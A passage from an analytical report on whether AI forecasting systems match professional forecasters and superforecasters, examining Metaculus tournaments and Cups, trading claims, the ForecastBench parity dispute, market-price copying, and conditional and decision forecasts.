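| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

Metaculus shows what these points mean with an example in which every question is a true coin flip. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time, and a rival who says 30% or 70% at random loses by about 9 points a question. By the same arithmetic, a rival who says 21% or 79% loses by about 20 points, and one who says 42% or 58% loses by a little over one point.

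The bots did not gain on the Pros over the first four tournaments, although they were probably improving. A bot that Metaculus built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and changed only slightly fell from 4th place in the first tournament to 82nd in the fourth, as newer models entered. The Pros had more practice by then, and in 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which were difficult for the bots.

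At the end of 2024 the bots' main weakness was refinement, or how well their forecasts separated questions that resolved Yes from those that resolved No. That quarter's "team" was a single bot, because it had done so much better than the rest. It was about as well calibrated as the Pros, but its average forecast was only 26 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 44 points for the Pros.

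By spring 2026, bots had closed most of the gap with professional forecasters. The interval for the spring 2026 match doesn't overlap with the one for mid-2025, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The bots also used much newer models. The ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or later in their final forecasts. Metaculus's series has no match between mid-2025 and spring 2026, so it can't show when the gap narrowed.

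Other estimates from the same platform show the bots further behind. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass the Pros by mid-2027, but the projection is based on a leaderboard that gives models a standard prompt and leaves out elaborate scaffolds. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander extended a trend line and added a rough allowance for scaffolding, which put the best bots of July 2026 at about 31 points on the leaderboard's scale, compared with 36 for the Pros. The direct match is better evidence because it doesn't rely on these adjustments.

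### Why the spring result is not a tie

Metaculus could not show that the Pros were better in spring 2026. Its test gave a p-value of 0.247, meaning that if the two teams were equally accurate, the Pros would still lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time. This is weak evidence that the Pros were better, and it doesn't show that the teams were equal. The confidence interval runs from the bots being nearly 5 points worse to their being more than 2 points better. A gap of nearly 5 points is about what a forecaster would lose by answering 35% or 65% to coin-flip questions.

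Ninety-nine questions are too few to tell these possibilities apart. The interval's width implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 800 questions for the interval to typically exclude zero.

A question from late 2024 shows how much one lucky answer can matter. The bot's forecast assumed Nvidia was worth $1.2 trillion, when it was worth $3.6 trillion, and gave it a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The Pros gave it 72%. Nvidia was not the most valuable, so the bot's mistake earned it 124 points. A single win of that size in spring 2026 would have moved the average by 1.26 points, about as much as the Pros' whole lead.

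The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions. If each question were a coin toss, they would win at least that many less than 1% of the time. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A team whose forecasts are closer to 0% and 100% than its opponent's tends to win many questions by a little and lose a few by a lot, so counting wins doesn't show which team is more accurate. The Pros forecast this way in late 2024, when the lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2% and the lowest fifth of the bot's averaged 7%.

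People have misread such a result before. The bots' deficit at the end of 2024 was also not statistically significant, and Metaculus published it under the title "Bots Are Closing The Gap". One reader who skimmed the article commented that he took its message to be that bots were almost as good as the Pros. Four months later, Metaculus titled its next analysis "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots".

### Individual forecasters and types of question

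Metaculus also ranked the spring forecasters individually on the shared questions, and nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas came 10th and 11th, just ahead of the lowest-ranked Pro. In mid-2025, all ten Pros had finished above every bot.

This ranking makes the bots look weaker than the team match does. One probable reason is that the Pros could read each other's forecasts, so each Pro's answer already drew on what the others knew. The bots worked separately, so they had more to gain from being combined. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The ranking also adds up points, which penalises bots that miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut placed 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average score would have put it fifth, though with a very wide margin of error.

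The bots' results varied by type of question.

| Type of question | January–March 2025 | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | −9.8 | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −37.5 | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −8.7 | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The spring column is based on 63 yes-or-no questions, 9 multiple-choice questions and 21 numeric ones, so the multiple-choice and numeric scores could easily be noise. The drop in the number of multiple-choice questions since the previous match explains little of the improvement, because the mid-2025 bots would still have scored about −19 with the spring mix of questions.

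The numeric questions, such as the average price of petrol in April, helped narrow the gap between the bots and the professionals. On the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions together, the bots trailed by 2.8 points. Many of a strategist's questions, such as whether a government will sign a treaty, are of these two types.

### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with about fifty questions a season, in which bots and people compete as individuals. A typical question is how much Brent crude oil will cost on a given date. The table gives the best AI placing reported for each recent Cup and that of one of Metaculus's own simple bots, as listed in Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026).

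| Cup | Best AI placing | Metaculus's simple bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, in the top ten | 37th of 551 |
| Autumn 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 23rd of 539 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 33rd of 1,130 |
| Summer 2026 | Jeffrey Liang's bot, 1st | Not reported |

The simple bots' rankings are inflated because many entrants answer only a few questions. Among people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the same bots ranked 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54.

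The summer 2026 Cup ended on 5 September, and a bot won for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. Liang, a self-described polymath from Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. FutureSearch's system came fifth, and Preseen's missed the top five. Hürriyet Daily News reports only that two AI models took the top places, and because its article is about FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, readers could easily assume that these companies built the winners. Neither newspaper identifies the AI that came second. The previous autumn Cup ended in January, so the next result is probably some months away.

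Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Before it ended, a forecaster who works with Preseen wrote in Telling the Future that he now thought bots were close to human performance, which he had doubted a year earlier. Even so, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes the Cups as closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head contests. Many of the best human forecasters may not have entered, since the human entrants were competing for a share of only $5,000.

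Luck also has a large effect over fifty questions. If two equally good forecasters' scores differed on individual questions as much as the two teams' scores did in the spring match, chance alone could easily put one of them 5 points per question ahead after fifty questions. In the spring ranking of individuals, fewer than 7 points separated the first Pro from the last. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky.

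A single question can move a forecaster several places in the rankings. In the early 2025 Cup, entrants had to predict where the better of two Metaculus bots would finish. That bot, built on OpenAI's o1, was 34th at the time. According to Wilson and Bash of Metaculus, it predicted its own place much better than the other entrants did and rose to 25th of 617 when the question was scored.

Results are also unstable from one season to the next. When Astral Codex Ten checked midway through summer 2026, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. Liang's win is more convincing than a single Cup result would be on its own, because his bot was also leading Metaculus's separate summer tournament for bots, which had 297 scored questions in its spring edition.

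Part of the bots' advantage in the Cup may come from persistence. The scoring rewards being close to the truth for as long as possible, so forecasters gain by updating whenever there is news. A bot can check fifty questions every day without getting bored. According to Telling the Future, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Its author estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. This diligence would help a strategist too, but it is different from better judgement about the same evidence.

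### Trading profits

Some AI forecasting companies and their founders are said to have made money by trading. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which Hindustan Times calls the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. Another founder told Alexander that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. These companies sell forecasts, and none of the articles includes audited accounts or a full list of trades, so the figures are best treated as self-reported.

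Even if they are accurate, they don't show that the AIs forecast better than the best human forecasters. Alexander points out that a person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out what to bet, and can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. When Alexander asked Summer if he could repeat the feat, Summer said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it. His answer supports this explanation.

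Traders can also skip any market where they have no advantage, while a forecaster in a Metaculus match falls behind by skipping questions. A strategist who needs to know whether a treaty will hold can't switch to an easier question.

The public also hears mostly about the winners. Someone with no skill who bets at fair prices has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million. Prediction markets have millions of users, so a few could get such returns by luck if enough of them kept betting all their winnings. Few people bet like that, and skill probably played a part here. A list of every trade, including those on abandoned accounts, would show how much skill contributed.

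Trading records are most informative when they compare the AI with the market on a fixed set of events. The *Financial Times* did this with US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024, and the AI only matched the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, which describes the test, adds that the AI's explanation of one forecast mentioned relying heavily on market information. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has reasons to play down AI. Preseen's bot, however, beat every human in a Metaculus finance tournament, and Alexander guesses that bots are very slightly better than the best people in finance and very slightly worse elsewhere.

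### Is there a ceiling near human performance?

Even if the bots have nearly caught up with the Pros, they may not pass them by a wide margin. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that events such as elections involve a lot of chance that no forecaster can predict, and that skilled people are already close to the highest accuracy possible. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at geopolitical forecasting, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

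The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit on accuracy to be at the human level. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that the best available forecasters have changed repeatedly. An observer in 1980 might have placed the limit at professional pundits, and one in 2010 at individual superforecasters, before teams did better still. This history is a good reason to distrust any claim that today's best forecasters have reached the limit. But the best forecasters would also have kept changing if each improvement were smaller than the last, so the history doesn't show that much room remains.

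In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at it. A 2010 study he co-wrote on American football, baseball and film revenues gives some support to this view. It found that prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than very simple statistical models, reducing the typical error by about 3% for sport and 6% for films.

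Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus, the Pros' Brier scores are about 0.13 better than the score for always answering 50%, while in the sports data the best forecasts were only 0.04 better. Reeves had already partly addressed this objection by analysing lopsided football games separately, and the markets' advantage was still small in those games. Alexander's comparison shows that world events are more predictable than football, but not how much the Pros have left to learn, because many of the questions they get right may be easy.

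Alexander gives 70–30 odds that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. On a scale where the best bots score about 30, the Pros 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, his three estimates of AI's maximum score are 56, 65 and 85. The first assumes that AI will improve on people by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study. The second is based on the lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters, and the third on the lead of chess programs over human champions. Alexander admits that much of this is napkin maths, and the chess comparison doesn't show how predictable events such as wars are.

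His translation into probabilities is more useful. If a market gives 50% to an event that will happen, AIs with those maximum scores would on average say 54%, 56% or 62%. Even a four-point average gain can reflect much larger moves away from the market, because the average includes the times when the AI moves the wrong way. A well-calibrated forecaster could average 54% on the events that happen by saying 64% on half of all the questions the market puts at 50%, and 36% on the other half. A funder deciding between two programmes would often want to know whether the forecast was 64% or 36%.

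The two sides also disagree about what a ceiling would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor propose forecasting as a test of their broader view that AI will seldom far exceed people at real-world tasks. Reeves thinks they could be right about forecasting and wrong about most other tasks. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, where an AI's failure to beat people would show nothing about its intelligence.

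### What would decide it

Alexander expects strong hints within a year and a decisive answer within two. The results so far can't settle the question. In the spring match, the bots did not lead, and the questions ranged from space to sport. The summer Cup compared bots with individuals, but the prediction is mainly about trained teams.

A fair test would use only geopolitical questions and a team of Pros. The organisers would have to say in advance how large a lead counts as "meaningful", because the number of questions depends on it. If scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, about 100 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 5 points, but a lead of 2 points would take about 650. The organisers would also have to limit the Pros' tools. One forecaster at Mantic told Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional helping him. If the Pros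 can do the same, they may keep up with the bots just by copying their forecasts.

A clear lead for the bots in two or three such matches would refute the prediction. If the scores instead stayed near zero while the underlying models kept improving at other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence for a ceiling.

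## ForecastBench and the dispute over parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench is the other main comparison between AI systems and elite human forecasters. It is much larger than a Metaculus match, with 500 new questions every two weeks. In July 2026 its maker, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up. But the superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and the leading AI systems have answered entirely different questions. The institute promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December, so the dispute is still about the 2024 forecasts.

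### Questions, prices and scores

Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates and public data. A question might be whether the Philippines will have more riots over a coming period than its recent average, or whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month. Forecasters answer each question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025).

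The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. Each question comes with a crowd probability, taken from trading prices or, on sites without trading, from users' forecasts. The institute records this probability when it builds the question set, usually ten days before forecasts are due. Entrants on the main "tournament" leaderboard receive it and may use any tools they like. A second, "baseline" leaderboard is for plain models, which don't receive the probability and cannot search.

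Entrants in different rounds face different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. The difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 60% and the event happened, the market scores 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09, so their adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, where a negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

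Dataset questions have no market price, so for these the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of the forecaster's general accuracy and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from everyone's results. This is like ranking two chess players who have never met by their results against common opponents. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a leading model of 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through the results of other language models.

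A forecaster's overall score is the plain average of the dataset and market scores. New systems wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard, because early rankings are unstable. A preliminary leaderboard shows results on dataset questions after about ten days. The longer wait looks sensible, since four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had dropped below by mid-April as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

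### From a projection to a claim of parity

In the first round, in summer 2024, the superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001). Karger and colleagues found that the leading models did only about as well as the median of members of the public with little or no forecasting experience. By October 2025 the models had passed the public, and the institute began to project when they would reach the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds updated the projection in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, and Kučinskas and colleagues updated it again in March, when the institute adopted the Brier Index.

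| Published | Best AI system | Superforecasters' lead (Brier score) | Projected parity (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.020 | November 2026 (December 2025 – January 2028) |
| January 2026 | Grok 4.20 preview and Cassi, tied | 0.017 | November 2026 (January 2026 – November 2027) |
| March 2026 | The same two | 0.017 | May 2027 (April 2026 – May 2028) |

Cassi AI builds forecasting systems. The change of scale alone accounts for two months of the final postponement, because a straight line in Brier scores is not straight in the Brier Index. The institute also fitted its trend lines to a handful of models, and the intervals assume that progress stays linear. Superforecasters expected a later date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey the institute published in February 2026, their median forecast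 for AI to beat the benchmark was 2028, while the experts' median was 2030.

The July statement therefore came ten months before the date in the institute's latest projection, but within its interval. The statement also makes a weaker claim, that several systems are "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, whereas the institute had projected when the AI trend line would reach the superforecasters' score.

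On market questions alone, the institute reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first time any model had done so. The institute regards these questions as in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because many require judgement about one-off events. The entry, Cassi-2026-05-10, took the lead on 29 June, 50 days after the date in its name, so it probably went ahead as soon as it was eligible to appear. If so, its score that summer came only from questions that resolved within about three months, while the superforecasters' questions had had two years to resolve.

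### Failing to find a difference

The institute tested each leading system against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters.

| System | One-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two submissions | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Cassi's system and the superforecasters about 41% of the time, so the data give no reason to think they differ. For the other systems, the figure is about 14–17%, which is slightly stronger evidence of a difference but still weak by the usual 5% standard.

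As with the Metaculus matches, failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two sides are equal, and the human sample here is small. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions, of which 57 had resolved by August 2026. Their other 521 scored forecasts come from only about 110 dataset questions, each asked for several dates, which makes many of the forecasts correlated. In August, the superforecasters' market score was 75.6 (95% interval roughly 73 to 80) and Cassi's was 76.6 (roughly 73 to 81). A system several points worse than the superforecasters could pass the institute's test.

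To show equality, the institute would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, say two points on the Brier Index, and then show that the true gap is smaller. It probably could not do this with the forecasts it has. Collecting more AI forecasts would reduce only the uncertainty about the AI systems' accuracy, not the uncertainty about the superforecasters'.

The institute acknowledges much of this. It warns that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that grows less reliable over time, that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It concludes that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Other writers have been less careful. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, for example, Scott Alexander cited ForecastBench when he wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or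 beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The benchmark provides better support for the claim that AI equals top human performance than for the claim that it beats it.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, has published the most detailed criticism of the claim, though some of its objections are stronger than others.

The main problem with the comparison is that the human forecasts are old. Age alone doesn't make them inaccurate, because the institute scores them on questions from 2024. But superforecasters working today would have better tools, including AI, and the institute has to compare scores across two years of different questions. On market questions, it assumes that beating the market by a given margin is equally hard in both years. If traders now use AI and prices have become more accurate, the superforecasters'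 margin was easier to achieve in 2024, and the comparison overstates their skill relative to the models. The age of the forecasts could therefore bias the result in either direction.

Good Judgment also argues that the superforecasters worked in conditions that made their forecasts worse. They answered a large number of questions under time pressure, largely alone, and hardly updated their answers. About eight people forecast each question, while even a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16, who can discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. This limited criticism seems right. The benchmark measures the median forecast of a small group of superforecasters working separately, which is weak evidence of how well the teams that clients pay for would do.

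A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd, since a crowd usually beats its individual members. That was a reasonable point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to the systems now at the top. In the run the institute described in January, Cassi combined forecasts from two OpenAI models, and xAI averaged eight forecasts from Grok.

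Another objection is that developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect and where the answers will come from, which the superforecasters did not in 2024. A company can therefore tune its system to the question templates, which makes the dataset results, where AI has done best, hard to interpret. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but this is weak evidence that a bot can be trusted on a question about a treaty.

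Market questions are harder to prepare for, though Good Judgment notes that some resemble dataset questions. Its examples are whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can estimate the first from sports records and the second from climate records.

### Copying the price

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that models may be repeating the market price instead of forecasting. The institute itself reported the first clear case, which was GPT-4.5. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. At the time, it had the best market score of any model, including newer and more capable ones.

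Good Judgment says it is "entirely unexplored" whether the top systems do the same. That slightly overstates it, because Cassi had explained in January how it used prices. Its system makes a forecast, compares it with the market, and asks a model to reconsider if the two differ a lot. This is a sensible way to forecast, and the superforecasters used prices too. One of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". But forecasters are only useful if they add something to the price, because anyone can look up the price itself for free.

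The *Financial Times* replay of US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market, also included superforecasters. Good Judgment reports that before the September 2025 meeting, which did produce a cut, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI fell below 90% before moving back towards the others. A week before that meeting, the AI had named two market-based trackers as its starting points. An earlier *Financial Times* analysis, summarised in Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data*, found that the superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024–2025.

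These results suggest that people can sometimes improve on a good market price and that this AI could not. But the Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the replay covers only about 14 decisions, all of the same kind and with very active markets. It also tested only one AI system.

### What a market score measures

ForecastBench has enough questions to test copying market prices more thoroughly. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what an entrant would score by submitting only those prices. Dominus is a pseudonym, so the credibility of the analysis depends on data and code that others can check.

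The calculation starts from the adjusted market score, *d*, which is a forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions. The institute adds back the market's average Brier score over the whole pool, *C*, and converts the result to the Brier Index:

Market score = (1 − √(*C* + *d*)) × 100.

On 11 August 2026, *C* was 0.0769. An entrant who submitted the price from the day forecasts were due would have *d* = 0 and score 72.3. The price shown to entrants is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score 0.0076 higher, so an entrant who copied it would score 70.9.

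| Forecaster | *d* | Market score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Anyone copying the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Anyone copying the price shown | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

An entrant can therefore get most of a good market score by copying the market price, which is a column in the question file. Cassi's 76.6 is less than six points above the score from copying, compared with 26.6 points above the coin-flip score of 50. Copying alone cannot explain Cassi's score, however, because no entrant could reach 76.6 that way.

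The method matches what the institute has published. Bastani and colleagues describe the same measure of difficulty and the same ten-day-old price, and the formula reproduces the superforecasters' published score. Dominus acknowledges that the institute disclosed the copying problem first.

Dominus's most striking result is less secure, because the test behind it uses a later market price than the one entrants were given. Dominus reports that of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than "the price they were handed", and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. But the test compares each entry's adjusted score with zero, which represents the price on the due date, so an entrant who copied the older price over thousands of questions could easily be among the 442.

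In a simpler count that uses the right price, 204 of 273 entries on the published leaderboard (75%) scored no higher than a forecaster that copied the price shown. The comparison includes no significance test, so it doesn't show how many of the 204 were just unlucky. It still supports the broad conclusion that most entrants would have lost nothing by submitting the price.

The finding that nobody demonstrably beat the market also needs qualifying, because it relies on the due-date price, a stricter standard than the one entrants were given. That standard is fair for systems that can look up the price on the due date, as many entrants can. Before the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) clearly beat the due-date price. Both results could be luck, since chance alone would produce about two like them among the 90 entries whose true edge might be zero.

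Dominus argues that the correction shouldn't apply to this pair, because other people had already singled them out. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since it began, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the market rankings. Choosing the top performer and then testing it on much of the same data overstates its skill, because any luck that helped it rank first also improves its test result.

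The same analysis explains why the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. *C* had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved, which lowered everyone's score. The rise in *C* also affects the ratio between forecasters' errors. In April, Good Judgment said that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', based on Brier scores of roughly 0.059 and 0.039. With August's value of *C*, the same difference in skill would make the AI's error only a third larger. Adjusted scores are safer to compare across dates.

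*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) provides a check by a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who has no part in the dispute. On 200 market questions from late 2025, the market price alone scored 81.5, an earlier version of Cassi's system scored 82.0, and Murphy's own system scored 83.8. The lead of Murphy's system over the market price was not statistically significant. These scores have no difficulty adjustment, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

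Murphy also built a baseline forecaster without a language model, which gives the market price on market questions and the historical rate on dataset questions. Across both halves of the benchmark, Murphy's main system was the only one of four AI systems to beat this baseline significantly, and most of its advantage came from the dataset half. He tested his system on events that had already happened, while its rivals had forecast them live. His filters seem to have removed most later information, since a second model flagged only 1.5% of the remaining search results, but the comparison still favours his system somewhat.

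### When there is no price to start from

Strategists usually have no prediction market price to start from. There may be a market on whether the United States and China will sign an AI agreement by next year, but probably not on whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre within six months of its opening. If an AI system starts from market prices on ForecastBench, its lead over superforecasters there is weak evidence of how well it would forecast a question without a market.

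The institute runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the market price, which shows how much they depend on it. Dominus finds that they score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always answering 50%. These models can't search the web, so a forecasting bot that can should do much better than 51.5. But even Cassi's bot relied on the market price. In January, reconsidering its disagreements with the price improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, when its remaining gap to the superforecasters was 0.017.

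The market questions are also easier than most strategic ones because about half of them have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, meaning traders consider them almost settled. Dataset questions have no market price, but they come with the current value of the thing being forecast and usually a long record of past values, which wouldn't exist for a new kind of treaty. The superforecasters' dataset forecasts have been tested only up to a year ahead, since their three-year forecasts don't fall due until July 2027.

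The Metaculus matches are a better guide for questions without a market price, and each match uses new human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led the latest match by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). That is consistent with rough parity, although bots can still search for prices on related markets, and these questions are also short-term.

A simple experiment could test whether the apparent parity of Cassi's system depends on having a market to consult. The institute could give the best systems the same market questions with and without the price, block them from looking it up, and ask a new group of superforecasters to do both as well. If Cassi's system lost much more accuracy without the price than the people did, its parity would depend on the market. The autumn round could have included such a comparison, but the institute's announcement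 doesn't mention one. According to Dominus, the institute plans to retire its baseline leaderboard, the only one that withholds prices.

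## Questions the real world cannot score quickly: conditional, causal, extreme and long-range

A funder deciding whether to back a campaign for a pause on AI training needs to know what a pause would change. Most forecasting tournament questions are about single events due within months, while strategy work relies more on conditional, causal, extreme and long-range questions.

| Kind | Example | Why tournaments rarely score it |
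| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | If Congress passes a pause next year, will an AI disaster happen by 2029? | The question counts only if the pause happens |
| Causal | Would a pause make a disaster less likely? | History runs once, so nobody sees the alternative |
| Extreme | Will AI cause a hundred times more damage than any incident so far? | Such events are too rare to fill a test |
| Long-range | Will a treaty signed in 2030 still hold in 2050? | The answer takes decades to arrive |

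There is little direct evidence on conditional questions. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year ago, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters, and hoped to have a better measure in a few months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi is "pretty confident" in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, but sales don't measure accuracy.

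### How a conditional forecast can mislead about cause

Suppose a pause on AI training would always reduce the risk of disaster, but Congress is much more likely to impose one after an early accident. The table divides 1,000 imaginary futures by whether the accident happens and whether the pause happens.

| | Pause | No pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early accident | 50 futures, 15 with a disaster (30%) | 50 futures, 20 with a disaster (40%) |
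| No early accident | 20 futures, 1 with a disaster (5%) | 880 futures, 88 with a disaster (10%) |

Disaster follows in 16 of the 70 futures with a pause (23%) and in 108 of the 930 without one (12%). A perfectly accurate conditional forecast would show disaster as about twice as likely with a pause, even though the pause lowers the risk in both rows. This happens because most of the futures with a pause began with an accident, and few of the others did.

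To find the effect of the pause, a forecaster has to compare futures that started the same way. An early accident happens in 10% of futures. If Congress paused training in all of them, the risk would be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%. If it never did, the risk would be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a real example. Claude Opus 5 put the chance of more than $1 billion in damage from an AI-caused event at 62% if the United States passed a pause before the end of 2026, and at 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause itself a 1.5% chance, on the reasoning that only a major shock could get one through Congress in a few weeks. This is a sensible answer to the conditional question, but a policymaker could easily read it as a reason to oppose the pause. The 62% would also be very hard to check, because a condition with a 1.5% chance would be met in only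 about one such question in 67.

The conditional forecast is the right one for people who can't influence the condition, such as an analyst asking what a sudden pause would signal. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch's guide to its software, recommends conditional forecasts for that purpose. Comparing forecasts under different conditions can also help find cruxes.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that an AI could get causal answers by doing the arithmetic above on a larger scale. It would forecast the outcome under every combination of the relevant background facts, then change only the decision and forecast again. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he knew of no study of how well it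 works. The method fails if the list of facts omits something that affects both the decision and the outcome, or if it includes a consequence of the decision. For example, holding later spending on computing power fixed would hide one of the main ways a pause might work.

### Decision forecasts

FutureSearch instead asks its forecaster to imagine being in the room as the decision-maker's adviser. The user names an outcome and a set of options, such as donating nothing, $100 or $1,000. The prompt tells the model to forecast the outcome separately under each option, allowing for how other people would react. For instance, a large donation might attract other funders if it is public, but not if it is anonymous.

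FutureSearch says the method requires four assumptions:

- One specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts reasoning about what would make its members agree.
- The decision-maker supplies the full context. If the forecaster knows everything that the decision-maker knows, the choice itself gives away nothing new about the state of the world.
- The decision is soon, which leaves little time for a shock that changes both the decision and the outcome.
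- The decision is hard to undo. Otherwise "no" may only mean "not this month".

These assumptions fit a grant well but not a legislative pause, because Congress has hundreds of members and can repeal what it passes. A treaty between two governments has the same problem. FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed its own pause example.

In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, FutureSearch applied the method to 18 AI safety proposals at three levels of funding, at a total cost of $57. Each forecast is the chance that, by the end of 2028, outsiders will use the project's work in some documented way or publicly commit to using it. For three of the proposals, the company also gave a Claude Code agent the same inputs and framing.

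| Proposal and outcome | No donation | Partial | Full | Claude Code, no donation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians outside the US sign its statements | 39% | 54% | 70% | 55% |
| Transluce: two AI labs or government institutes document using its tools | 21% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| GPAI Policy Lab: an outside body uses or cites its proof-of-training work | 11% | 16% | 27% | 28% |

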